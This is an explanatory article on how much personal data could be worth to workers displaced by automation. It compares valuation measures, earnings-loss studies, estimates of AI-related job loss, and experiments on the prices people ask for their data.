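# How much personal data could be worth to people displaced by automation

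## What does it mean to say that personal data is worth money?

Personal data is information that people supply about themselves, or that others record or infer about them, such as what they write, photograph, record and buy, and where they go. Advertising platforms and AI developers earn money from it but mostly don't pay the people it comes from. Since the 1990s, economists, technologists and politicians have argued that these companies should pay, and some now present data income (any money a person receives because someone uses their data) as a way to make up for wages lost to automation. Whether it could depends on how much the data is worth, which depends heavily on what "worth" means.

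Kathryn Sullivan worked for Australia's Commonwealth Bank for 25 years. For the last few, she wrote scripts for the bank's customer service chatbot, Bumblebee, and tested its answers. She expected a new post when that job ended, but the bank made her and 44 colleagues redundant, according to SBS's *Kathryn lost her banking job to a chatbot*. The bank offered them a chance to stay after their union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. Michael West Media's *Worker who lost job to chatbot confronts bank bosses* (2025) reports that Sullivan told the bank's annual meeting some of the jobs on offer were not the workers' old ones.

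The bank had paid Sullivan a salary while she wrote the scripts, and it planned to keep them after it stopped paying her. In *CBA’s AI debacle a case study in what not to do*, the Finance Sector Union asks the government for consultation, paid retraining, fairer redeployment, and protections over who holds workers' data and how they use it. It doesn't ask for workers to be paid for the data, though others have been telling workers for some time that their data is worth something.

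### Where the idea came from

Kenneth Laudon, an information systems professor at New York University, proposed national markets in personal information in *Markets and privacy* (1996). People would own the information about themselves. They could sell it, usually through an intermediary that would bundle the records of a thousand people with similar characteristics and trade the bundles on an exchange, as Laudon (1997), in *Extensions to the Theory of Markets and Privacy*, explained. The purpose was privacy. The law gave ownership to whoever collected the information, so the price was too low and companies used too much of it; replacing a wage did not come into the argument. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, brought automation in with the book *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), which made the case that software that seems to replace people runs on information people supplied, and that they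 should get small payments when a program uses it. The idea reached electoral politics when Gavin Newsom (2019), in *State of the State*, an address to California's legislature, went from workers who are "displaced, devalued, and disconnected" to a promised "Data Dividend" within a few paragraphs, telling Californians that "your data has value, and it belongs to you". Newsom named no amount. (The founder of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that had campaigned for California's privacy law, took credit for the idea, StateScoop reported.)

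The proposals of 2026 focus more on AI than on data. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the American public a half share in the largest AI companies. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, linked the bill to the fact that those companies train their models on content real people produced. In August, Liam Byrne (2026), in *A Piece of the Machine*, called for a British National AI Dividend Fund. Signatories of The AI Pledge for Humanity, a campaign for a universal basic income, hold that "AI was trained on the labor of all". By October, Anthropic had promised 5 percent of its shares to a fund for the public benefit, as Cellini (2026) recounted in *A Share of the Rent*. Data is part of the moral case for some of these schemes, but a shareholding pays out whether or not anyone has worked out what a person's data is worth, whereas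 Laudon's market could not have run without a price.

### What there is to sell

Someone in Sullivan's position has several quite different things that a company might pay for.

Behavioural records are the traces people leave when they search, buy, click or move around. Advertising platforms use them to decide who sees which advertisement, but shops were buying them long before that. Laudon described the supermarket discount card, which gives customers money off selected goods and ties each purchase to a name so that the shop can sell the record to marketers and manufacturers. Free email and social networks similarly give people a service in exchange for their data. These are real payments in kind, but people can't use them to pay rent, so data income here means only money.

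Developers also train models on writing, images and recordings that people have already made for their own reasons. Often the person who made the material does not control it. According to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026), Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for access to what Reddit's users have written, and the users get none of the money.

People also do data work, producing data on request for a wage or a fee. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) describes how the start-up Mercor pays doctors, lawyers and other professionals to help machines perform as they do. Some people who take such jobs have already lost work to AI. Katya, who appears in a magazine feature excerpted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up after AI had automated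 much of her content marketing work. Others never got the job they trained for, such as a graduate in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* who found no staff job in a newsroom and went to label AI-generated videos for Meta. Sullivan's scripts were also data work, but the buyer was her own employer.

It matters which of these a politician means, because Katya can say what she earns in an hour, but nobody bills for their search history.

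### Five measures of worth

Personal data is hard to value, partly because companies use it in many situations and for many purposes. The OECD's *Exploring the Economics of Personal Data* therefore starts by comparing methods of valuing it. Five measures recur in the debate.

- Willingness to accept is the smallest payment for which a person would hand over given data.
- Average revenue per user is a company's revenue in a period divided by its number of users.
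- Marginal value is what a buyer gains from one more person's data when it already holds everyone else's.
- Replacement cost is what it would cost to pay people to produce a dataset again from nothing.
- The price actually paid is what a buyer hands over in a real transaction, to whoever the seller is.

People call all of these "the value of your data", but they can differ by factors of thousands for the same data. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a woman who has lost her job has posted on a social network five times a week for ten years, or 2,600 times in total. The network has 100 million users, takes in $5 billion a year from advertising, and licenses everyone's posts to one AI developer for $60 million a year. Only the $60 million is a real figure, taken from the Reddit deal.

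She may say she would want at least $500 for the ten years of posts, because some of them are about her mother's illness and she does not like the thought of strangers reading them. This minimum price is her willingness to accept. It measures her reluctance to sell, and a buyer has no reason to pay it unless the posts are worth that much to the buyer.

The network's average revenue per user is $5 billion divided by 100 million, or $50 a year. This is more than the company makes from a user's data, because it is revenue before the company pays for staff and servers, and because advertisers are paying for her attention as well as for what the network knows about her. If she deleted all her old posts but kept scrolling, the company might well still earn most of the $50.

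Replacement cost gives a much larger figure. If a post takes five minutes to write, 2,600 of them take about 217 hours, and at $20 an hour the network would have to pay her about $4,300 to write them again. If all 100 million users post as much as she does, the total is about $430 billion, roughly 7,000 times the yearly licence fee. This is a fair estimate of the effort that went into the posts, but nobody will ever pay that much because the posts already exist.

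The marginal value of her posts is what they would add if the developer already had the posts of the other 99,999,999 users. An equal share of the licence fee is 60 cents a year. If the fee is roughly what the whole collection is worth to the developer, her posts add less than that, because each extra batch of data improves a model by less than the one before. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report this pattern from research on language models, but caution that nobody knows whether it holds for more specialised data.

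The price actually paid is $60 million a year, and it goes to the network. She would get 60 cents a year if the network paid it all out in equal shares, and nothing if it kept the money, as Reddit does.

Only this last measure describes money that changes hands, and only the part that reaches her is data income. The other measures limit what she could get. She will not sell for less than her willingness to accept, and a buyer dealing with her alone will not offer more than the marginal value. In the example, she wants $500 and the buyer gains well under a dollar a year, so no price suits both. If she stopped minding about her privacy altogether, she could sell, but only for cents. To get more, she would have to increase what the buyer would lose if she refused, for instance by refusing together with many others. This is the idea behind data unions, which are organisations that bargain over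 data on behalf of many people.

In the 1990s, companies argued that a single name and address is worth nothing, and that the value belonged to them because they created it by collecting and combining records. Laudon replied that a thief who repairs a stolen car, paints it and adds it to a fleet has added value but still does not own the car. This seems right about ownership to the extent that people own such information to begin with, which they mostly did not under the law of the time. But the analogy doesn't help set a price, because a single car is worth a good deal without the fleet, while one person's posts are worth very little without everyone else's. Car theft also deprives the owner of the car, whereas people still have their data after a company copies it.

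### Selling the same data more than once

Economists call a good nonrival if many parties can use it at once without using it up. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) gives a kilogram of rice and an hour of an accountant's time as examples of rival goods. A million labelled images are nonrival because any number of firms can train on them without depleting them.

This seems to help sellers, since the woman with 2,600 posts can license them to ten developers as easily as to one. If each pays her 60 cents a year, she gets $6. Jones and Tonetti base much of their theory on such repeat sales. They compare an economy in which firms own data with one in which consumers do. Firms may hoard data because they fear that selling it will help a competitor displace them. Consumers don't have this fear, so they weigh their privacy against the money and sell to all interested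 parties. For example, patients who owned their medical images could sell them to every group working on software to detect skin cancer, whereas a hospital might keep them to itself. In Jones and Tonetti's numerical example, consumer ownership comes close to the best achievable outcome over a broad range of assumptions.

That result concerns the welfare of the whole economy, which gains because more firms use the same data. It does not imply that any one person would receive a large payment. Nonrivalry also works against the seller. A buyer that wants an advantage over its rivals will pay extra for exclusive access, but a person cannot easily promise this, because selling the data again costs nothing and does not use it up. Jones and Tonetti assume that consumers cannot commit to a single buyer. Companies with lawyers are better able to promise exclusivity. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note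 that most licences for training data are non-exclusive, that exclusive ones such as News Corp's deal with OpenAI command a premium, and that data loses value as access to it spreads. They also point out that a buyer cannot judge the quality of data without inspecting it, but a buyer who has inspected all of it may have a copy.

Researchers disagree about how nonrival data is in practice. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects that Jones and Tonetti's conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas accept the principle but point out that data ages and that some uses make it less useful for others. For example, once a test's questions have leaked into a model's training data, the test no longer measures much. Data still isn't used up the way rice is, but the tenth sale may bring in less than the first.

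Data work is part rival and part nonrival, which helps explain why it pays by the hour. Katya's hour is as rival as the accountant's. If she spends it writing copy for one company, she can't spend it working for another, so the company has to pay enough to get her to do the work. The copy she produces is nonrival, and the company can keep using it for years without paying her again.

### One-off payments and yearly income

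Many payments for data are made once, while a wage is paid every month, so comparing the two takes some arithmetic. Ten years of posts are a stock, a fixed quantity that a person can hand over in an afternoon, whereas a wage is a flow, an amount paid each year for as long as the job lasts.

Laudon suggested pricing a bundle of personal information as one would price an investment, by adding up the money it will bring in over the years and counting later money for less. If data brings its holder an amount A at the end of each year for T years, and the interest rate is r, it is worth

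A/(1 + r) + A/(1 + r)² + … + A/(1 + r)ᵀ

today, minus whatever it cost to acquire. A buyer might pay somewhat more, Laudon added, if knowing one thing about people makes it possible to learn others later.

The same formula can convert a lump sum into an income. For payments that continue forever, it simplifies to A/r, so at 4 percent interest a lump sum supports a permanent yearly income of 4 percent of its value. The $500 that the woman in the example wanted for her posts would bring in $20 a year. Even the full replacement cost of $4,300, which no buyer would pay, would bring in $172 a year. To replace $10,000 of lost yearly pay, she would need a one-off payment of $250,000.

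Some payments for data recur. Reddit gets its fee every year because its users keep writing and the licence is for continuing access. Advertisers need new behavioural records because old ones go stale. Both kinds of income depend on a continuing supply of data, and both currently go to the platform. Data work also provides continuing income while it lasts, but in an excerpt published by Longreads, the journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed dozens of data workers, expects any particular job to end once machines can imitate the skill. Sullivan spent years of paid work writing and testing her scripts. Once the bank had the finished scripts, it believed it no longer needed her continuing work.

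## How much income does a displaced worker lose?

Kathryn Sullivan lost her salary when the bank made her redundant. Most people who lose a job eventually find another, often at lower pay. Economists define the earnings loss as the difference between what a displaced worker earns and what they would have earned had they kept the job. Data income would have to match that difference.

A displaced worker's loss is the difference between what she earns now and what she would have earned had she kept her job. Nobody can observe the second amount, so economists estimate it from the pay of similar workers who kept their jobs. Suppose a woman earned $6,000 a quarter before losing her job and earns $5,000 five years later, when similar workers who kept their jobs earn $6,500. She has lost $1,500 a quarter. Comparing only her own pay before and after the layoff would understate the loss at $1,000.

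### Comparing leavers with stayers

Long-serving workers who left struggling firms lost an average of 25 percent of their yearly earnings over the long term, according to *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993). The 1992 working paper used payroll tax records for 5 percent of Pennsylvania's workforce, which showed each person's quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986. The sample was limited to people who had worked for the same firm since at least 1974. About 9,600 of them left between 1980 and 1986, and about 14,000 stayed. The records don't include reasons for leaving, so the main results cover only firms that had shrunk by more than 30 percent, where most leavers had probably lost their jobs rather than quit.

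Their basic model is

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βxᵢₜ + Σₖ δₖDᵏᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

where yᵢₜ is the earnings of worker i in quarter t. The term αᵢ stands for whatever makes that worker permanently better or worse paid than others, γₜ for what happened to everyone's pay in that quarter, xᵢₜ for age and sex, and εᵢₜ for chance. Dᵏᵢₜ equals 1 if the worker left the firm k quarters earlier and 0 otherwise, so δₖ is the earnings loss k quarters after leaving.

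Because k can be negative, the model also measures losses before the layoff. Pay began to fall about three years before workers lost their jobs, and in their last quarter on the job it was $1,000 below its expected level (in 1987 dollars). If Jacobson and colleagues had used only one year of earlier pay for comparison, they would have found a loss nearly 50 percent smaller. Six years after the layoff, workers still earned $1,500 a quarter less than expected, and their pay had recovered little since the third year.

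Some workers lost much more than others. Manufacturing workers who found a job in the same narrow industry ended up 20 percent below their expected earnings, while those who left manufacturing ended up 38 percent below. Five years after losing their jobs, people from finance and services were losing about $2,530 a year, compared with $11,200 for people from steel and other primary metals. A bank employee in Sullivan's position might therefore lose less than 25 percent.

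Pennsylvania in the early 1980s was also an unusually bad place to lose a job. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) gives national figures, based on Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. It compares men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with similar men who stayed in theirs. The laid-off men were 50 or younger, had been in the job for at least three years, and worked at firms with 50 or more employees. Those who lost their jobs while the economy was growing earned 25 percent less in the first year, and still about 10 percent less ten to twenty years later. In recessions, the first-year loss was 39 percent and the lasting loss was 15 to 20 percent.

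Davis and von Wachter also added up twenty years of losses, discounting later losses at 5 percent a year. The average loss was 1.7 years of former pay, and women lost slightly less, at 1.5 years. Men lost 1.06 years of pay if they lost their jobs when unemployment was under 5 percent, and 2.82 years if it was 8 percent or more.

Employers may lay off their weakest staff first, and those people might have fallen behind anyway, so both studies rely on mass layoffs, in which a firm sheds good workers along with bad ones. Davis and von Wachter also cite a comparison of everyone at firms that had mass layoffs, including those who kept their jobs, with everyone at firms that did not. It found very similar losses. The choice of comparison group matters somewhat, since adding people who quit or left in smaller layoffs to that group cuts the estimated loss by about a quarter.

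### When technology takes the job

These estimates combine layoffs of every kind, and workers whose skills have been automated could plausibly lose more than those whose employer went out of business. *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (2020), which covers job losses in the Great Recession, traces the loss mainly to lower hourly wages rather than shorter hours. The most likely reasons are that workers can no longer use specific skills, or that they lose a job that suited them well. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. New jobs in a worker's old occupation require new skills, and workers who lack them move to lower-paying occupations that still use the skills they have.

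In April 2026, Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels examined job losses caused by technology (Fortune, 2026). They followed more than 20,000 Americans through four decades of survey data, according to the CHRO Association, and compared people from shrinking, routine-heavy occupations with people from steadier ones. Those who had lost jobs to technology took longer to find work, and their pay cut on returning was over 3 percent larger. Futurism reports that their earnings growth over the next decade was nearly 10 percent behind that of their peers. This could mean that their pay ended up about 10 percent lower, which would agree with Davis and von Wachter's figure for good years, or that it grew nine-tenths as fast, which would be a far smaller loss.

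The most recent official figures show how displaced workers are faring now, though they have no comparison group. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) counts 3.3 million Americans who lost a job they had held for at least three years between 2023 and 2025. In January 2026, 66 percent of them were working again. Among those who had gone from one full-time job to another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier. Some of that 49 percent will still have lost earnings, because they missed raises they would have had in the old job.

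### Two reference cases

Full-time workers in the United States had median earnings of $1,232 a week in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). That is about $64,000 a year before tax. If Davis and von Wachter's percentages apply to a worker on this wage who loses her job while the economy is growing, she earns about $16,000 less in the first year and still earns about $6,400 a year less much later.

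Unemployment insurance covers part of the first-year loss. States set their own benefits, so this case uses an assumed benefit of half her former pay for 13 weeks, or about $8,000. This is fairly generous, since 13 weeks without work would alone account for the whole 25 percent loss. Her first-year loss after benefits is then about $8,000. The lasting loss stays at $6,400 because the benefits will have run out. Davis and von Wachter note that even Germany's longer-lasting benefits replace only a modest share of what displaced workers lose.

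A recession would raise the first-year loss to about $25,000 before benefits and the lasting loss to between $9,600 and $12,800. Someone who never finds another job loses the full $64,000 a year. Making up for twenty years of losses in the growing economy would take a single payment of about $102,000, or 1.59 years' pay.

The people most at risk from AI may earn less than this. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) estimates that 6.1 million Americans work in occupations, mostly clerical and administrative, that are highly exposed to AI and whose workers have little capacity to adapt. Median pay in office and administrative support is $1,011 a week, so the same 10 percent loss would be about $5,300 a year. The loss may also be harder on people with little savings, who often have to take a worse job sooner, as Brookings notes.

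A call centre worker in the Philippines is a lower-wage example. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* puts pay there at 15,000 to over 120,000 pesos a month, or roughly $240 to $1,950. A worker towards the lower end might earn $500 a month, or $6,000 a year. If the American percentages apply to her, she would lose $1,500 in the first year and $600 a year after that, leaving out any benefits.

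| | US worker on median pay | Philippine call centre worker |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly pay before job loss | $64,000 | $6,000 |
| First-year loss | $16,000 | $1,500 |
| First-year loss after assumed benefits | $8,000 | $1,500 |
| Lasting loss per year | $6,400 | $600 |
| Yearly loss if she finds no new job | $64,000 | $6,000 |

The Philippine percentages are guesses, but some evidence supports the assumption that displaced workers earn less. In middle-income countries, half of the call centre workers who change jobs move to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. Only 10.8 percent move to technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. A payment of $600 a year from a global platform would cover the lasting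 loss in the Philippine case, but less than a tenth of the lasting loss in the American case.

The table omits some losses. Davis and von Wachter cite research on mature men who lost stable jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s. The men's death rates rose by as much as 100 percent in the following years. Children also do worse at school after a parent loses a job. People can lose the standing that came with their work and skills they spent years acquiring. Money for their data would not restore either.

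### How many people has AI displaced?

Nobody has a reliable count of jobs lost to AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' displacement survey records whether a workplace closed, work ran short or the employer abolished the position, but workers whose positions were abolished may not know whether AI was the reason. In April 2026, Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs estimated that about 16,000 American jobs were being lost to AI each month, or 192,000 a year, according to AlgeriaTech. By comparison, 7.4 million Americans lost jobs for all reasons over the three years to December 2025, or about 2.5 million a year.

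Call centres are among the most likely places to find an effect. Revelio Labs found that worldwide call centre headcount was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. It had also fallen from a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, which had not happened in any earlier quarter since 2009. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to move with other office work, but after ChatGPT appeared it stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. The timing suggests that chatbots were the cause but does not prove it. In the Philippines, Rogelberg reports, call centre jobs have nearly doubled to 2 million and unemployment has fallen. Emma Harrington, an economist Rogelberg interviewed, suggests that AI makes it easier to hire abroad by making language easier to trade. Rich countries could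 be losing call centre jobs both to software and to workers in countries such as the Philippines.

American office work shows a similar slowdown. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if 2005–2019 growth had continued. The estimate measures a shortfall from a trend, and most of the "missing" workers never held these jobs. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) makes a narrower comparison. It reports that employment in 18 occupations that the government considers exposed to AI fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8 percent. Those occupations have about 10 million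 jobs, so the gap in growth amounts to about 100,000 jobs.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the most detailed evidence of an effect, drawn from payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three fifths grew by about 10 percent. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, a gap that was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of job loss across the economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, which shrinks when they account for education and is larger in their sample than in national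 surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and young workers lost ground mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

Geoffrey Sanzenbacher of Boston College found that people aged 55 and over in occupations exposed to AI leave work more often than they did before ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *AI is ending older workers' careers early*. The increase he found is in unemployment, not retirement.

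Other researchers found little effect. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that, up to August 2025, US unemployment stayed fairly stable in occupations at every level of exposure. Average weekly earnings rose by $105 in the more exposed half of occupations and by about $60 in the rest. According to Digital Applied (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on pay or hours among 25,000 employees in Denmark.

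These results conflict less than they seem to. Unemployment figures sort people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one isn't counted under any occupation. Average pay in an occupation can rise when employers stop hiring beginners, because beginners earn the least. The null results are also imprecise. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) reworks several of them and gets estimates close to zero, but with margins of error wide enough to allow for some displacement. So by late 2026 AI had not caused mass unemployment, but it had probably slowed hiring.

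That slowdown makes the earnings loss harder to define. Jacobson and colleagues could compare a steelworker's pay before and after the job loss. A 23-year-old who has never been hired has no former wage to compare, though full-time workers aged 20 to 24 typically earn $802 a week, or nearly $42,000 a year. She would get nothing from a scheme that paid people in proportion to their lost wages, but she would get something from a dividend paid to everyone.

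## How much do people ask for when they sell their data?

Since at least 2005, researchers have tried to find out the smallest payment people would accept for their data, which is called their willingness to accept.

Asking people outright how much they want for their data doesn't work well. They have a reason to exaggerate if they think their answer will affect what they get, and no reason to think hard if they think nothing will come of it. Researchers therefore often use methods in which the price a person names determines whether she sells, but not how much she receives.

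### How to get an honest price

In a reverse second-price auction, the seller with the lowest bid wins and receives the second-lowest bid. Suppose Ana would sell a record of her browsing for no less than €5, and the lowest bid from anyone else is €8. If she bids €5, she wins and receives €8, €3 more than her minimum. If she bids €10 in the hope of getting more, she loses the auction and the extra €3. Bidding €7 wouldn't help either, because she would still receive €8.

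Now suppose the lowest rival bid is €3. An honest bid of €5 loses, and Ana keeps her data. If she bids €2 to make sure she wins, she has to sell data she values at €5 for only €3.

| Lowest rival bid | Ana bids €5 (honest) | Ana bids €10 | Ana bids €2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €8 | gains €3 | gains nothing | gains €3 |
| €3 | gains nothing | gains nothing | loses €2 |

More generally, if her true minimum is v and the lowest rival bid is x, she gains x − v when she wins and nothing when she loses. Her bid doesn't change x, the price she is paid if she wins, so it only determines whether she sells. She wants to sell only when x is greater than v, and bidding v ensures that, whatever the others bid.

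The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, which dates from 1964, replaces the rival bidders with a random number. A person states her minimum, the researchers draw a price, and she sells at the drawn price if it is higher than her minimum. The woman in the earlier example wanted $500 for ten years of posts. If she says $800 and the researchers draw $700, she misses a sale at $200 more than she wanted. If she says $300 and they draw $400, she has to sell for $100 less than she wanted.

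The cost of a wrong answer depends on how likely such draws are. If every price from $0 to R is equally likely, someone whose minimum is v but who states m loses, on average,

(m − v)²/2R

as long as neither v nor m is above R. With R at $1,000, saying $800 instead of $500 costs her $45 on average, but saying $550 costs only $1.25. People who round their prices therefore lose almost nothing. And someone whose minimum is above the highest price the researchers could draw can name any huge figure for free, so very high answers are less reliable than low ones.

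Neither method needs a buyer who thinks the data is worth the money. The payment depends on the other sellers' bids in the auction and on chance in the random draw.

### What people asked for

Carrascal, Riederer and colleagues (2013), in *Your Browsing Behavior for a Big Mac*, ran reverse second-price auctions with 168 people in Spain. In September 2011, the participants installed a browser plugin that interrupted them with pop-ups for two weeks. While someone was reading the news or checking a bank balance, a pop-up would ask for the smallest sum she would take for a particular piece of information about herself. This way, nobody had to remember later what they had been looking at. Once 20 people had bid on the same kind of information, the researchers held an auction and told the winner that they would use her data for six months. (They admitted after the study that they would not use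 it commercially.)

The median asking price was €7 for a record of what someone had clicked on a web page, and €25 for details such as age, address and salary. For more specific data, the price depended on the site. People wanted €15.50 for information about their finances and €12 for what they did on social networks, but only €2 for their searches. Prices varied widely even within one kind of data. The middle half of the prices for clicks ran from €1 to €38. People also asked for €5 whether they were selling one item or ten of the same kind, which suggests they had no price per item in mind.

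The winners received much less than these medians. Forty people won at least one auction, and their median payout was 45 cents. Everyone also got a €10 voucher for taking part, over 20 times what a typical winner earned from selling data. Payouts were low partly because 20 sellers competed for each sale and the payment came from the low end of the range of bids.

Carrascal and colleagues were deliberately vague about what they would do with the data, but participants in Benndorf and Normann's laboratory experiments, described in *The willingness to sell personal data*, knew that the buyer wanted theirs for marketing. In the published version (2018), roughly one in six participants refused to sell at all, and about as many sold for €2.50 or less. Those willing to sell wanted an average of €15 for their contact details and €19 for their Facebook data. These averages leave out the people who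 refused.

*Information Frictions and Heterogeneity in Valuations of Personal Data* (Collis, Moehring and colleagues, 2022) found far higher prices for people's complete Facebook archives, including photos and private messages. The study used the random draw with 4,149 American adults in the summer of 2021, after testing that everyone understood it. The median price was $750, but few people were close to it. Many asked for less than $250, and about a quarter asked for $10,000 or more. Collis and colleagues take the highest prices to mean that people did not want to sell. That seems right, so there is little point in averaging those prices or interpreting their exact amounts.

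The sales were real. The draw selected 18 people to upload their archives, and 14 did so and were paid. But the draw selected so few people that a participant could reasonably have guessed that a careless answer was unlikely to have consequences for her.

Collis, Moehring and Sen (2020), in *Economic Value of Data*, had earlier found lower median asking prices of $300 each for Facebook and Instagram data and $250 for Twitter data. Participants asked for much more when the wording made them think about handing the data over immediately, perhaps because a sale at some vague later date feels less real.

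### Real and hypothetical sales

Some of the most widely cited prices come from surveys, because asking people what they would do is much cheaper than buying their data. Prince and Wallsten (2020) surveyed people in six countries without buying any data. According to Collis and colleagues, the average American in that survey wanted $5 a month to let Facebook share information from texts sent through its Messenger service.

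Collis and colleagues compare this with their own result by spreading the price of each archive over the years its owner had used Facebook, which gives a median of $73 a year, or about $6 a month. They suggest that their figure is slightly higher because their participants faced a real chance of having to hand over everything. But the comparison depends on how one converts a one-off payment into a monthly one. At 4 percent interest, the median price of $750 produces $30 a year, or $2.50 a month, which is half of the $5 that Prince and Wallsten's respondents wanted. The two studies also priced different data, so it is hard to conclude from them whether people ask for more or less when the sale is real. Benndorf and Normann, however, report that their results differ from those of hypothetical questionnaires.

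### Why the prices vary so much

Twelve years of private messages should cost more than a record of a few clicks. But people also ask different prices for the same data, and the same person often changes her price when circumstances change.

Lin (2020), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, separates two reasons for wanting to keep data private. The intrinsic reason is that a person simply doesn't like others knowing things about her. The instrumental reason is that she expects to lose money if they know. She will sell for a payment P if

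P > c + ΔT

where c is her intrinsic dislike of sharing, in dollars, and ΔT is what she expects to lose because of how the buyer will use the data. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a car insurer gives a $100 discount to drivers it knows nothing about, but would give only $40 to a driver whose phone shows that she brakes hard. Then ΔT is $60, and if c is $5 she will not share her driving data for less than $65. A careful driver who dislikes sharing just as much, but who would get a $150 discount, has a ΔT of −$50. She would share without any payment, and would even give up as much as $45 to do so. The first driver might sell the same data for a little over $5 to someone who had nothing to do with insurance.

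In Lin's experiment, people could sell demographic details to a company. Their dislike of sharing for its own sake (intrinsic preference) varied more from person to person than their concern about the consequences (instrumental preference), and it did more to determine who sold. Based on intrinsic preference alone, the average price ranged from $0.14 to $2.37 per detail. A company that wanted a representative sample would need to pay up to $29.72 per person for a full profile, because it would have to persuade people who strongly dislike sharing as well as those who hardly mind.

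To set the instrumental part of their price, sellers need to know what the buyer will do with the data, and they usually don't. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* describes an experiment in which people could sell the results of a personality test. They sold less often, and asked for more, when the experiment emphasized that the recipient could profit by reselling the data. Fear of more people seeing the data did not explain the change, so the participants seem to have objected to someone else profiting from it. However, when Collis and colleagues told some of 500 people that their Facebook data was for research and others that it was for commercial purposes, the two groups' prices did not differ significantly. Perhaps "commercial purposes" is too vague to make people think of resale.

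Collis and colleagues also tested what happens when people learn how much money is at stake. After the participants in the main study had named their prices, some learned that Facebook expected to earn around $400 per North American user over three years. Others learned that Facebook had paid $400 to each affected user in a legal settlement. Everyone could then change their price, and 28.6 percent did. Among those who had asked for less than $400, 53 percent changed their price, nearly all of them by raising it. In a separate check, the researchers gave 251 people no new information before asking whether they wanted to change their price, and only six did.

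Most people who had asked for more than $400 didn't change their price. If they had been trying to guess a market price, they should have lowered it when they learned it was too high. So some prices were low because people didn't know what others earned from their data, but high prices seem to reflect how much people minded selling. A buyer offering slightly less than $400 could have bought archives from about 39 percent of participants before they learned what others earned, and from about 30 percent afterwards.

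A company that buys data can also push prices down through the design of its form, without telling people anything about the data. In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023) showed 5,028 Facebook users a list of possible payments and asked which ones they would accept for things such as their posts, their likes and their list of friends. The list ran from $0 to $50 for some participants and from $50 to $100 for others. People who saw the lower list asked for 37 to 53 percent less. Requiring people to opt out of sharing, rather than opt in, cut prices by a further 14 to 22 percent. With the lower list, however, the share of people who named extremely high prices or refused to sell at any price rose from 15.5 to 21.2 percent.

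### Giving up privacy and paying to keep it

People also want far more money to give up their privacy than they would pay to protect it (their willingness to pay). In a gift card study, the average payment people wanted for making their information public was 5.47 times the average they would pay to keep it private (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013, cited in Cofone, 2026, *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*). For other goods, the ratio is typically 2.92.

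One reason for the gap is that people can't pay more than they have, but can ask for as much as they like. Another is that people tend to mind losing something more than they would enjoy gaining it. If the woman who wanted $500 for her posts had the average ratio, she would pay only about $91 to keep them private. So the measured value of her posts depends heavily on whether she or the network starts out with the right to decide. Laudon wanted the law to give people ownership of their information, and this result suggests that the choice of owner would affect how much the information seems to be worth as well as who gets paid.

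Even the order of the options mattered in the gift card study. People could choose between a $10 card and a $12 card that offered less privacy. The $12 card was chosen by 57.8 percent of people when it was listed second and 73.3 percent when it was listed first. The order seems to have changed the choice of about 15 percent of people, which suggests that they didn't have a firm view on privacy.

### The "privacy paradox"

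Surveys regularly find that people care a great deal about privacy, yet many give it up for very little. Acquisti and Grossklags (2005) found that almost 90 percent of people said they were highly concerned about privacy, and that almost 90 percent would give their full name and address for a loyalty card. Researchers call this mismatch the privacy paradox. Some conclude that people do not really value their privacy. If so, a low asking price accurately reflects how little they value it.

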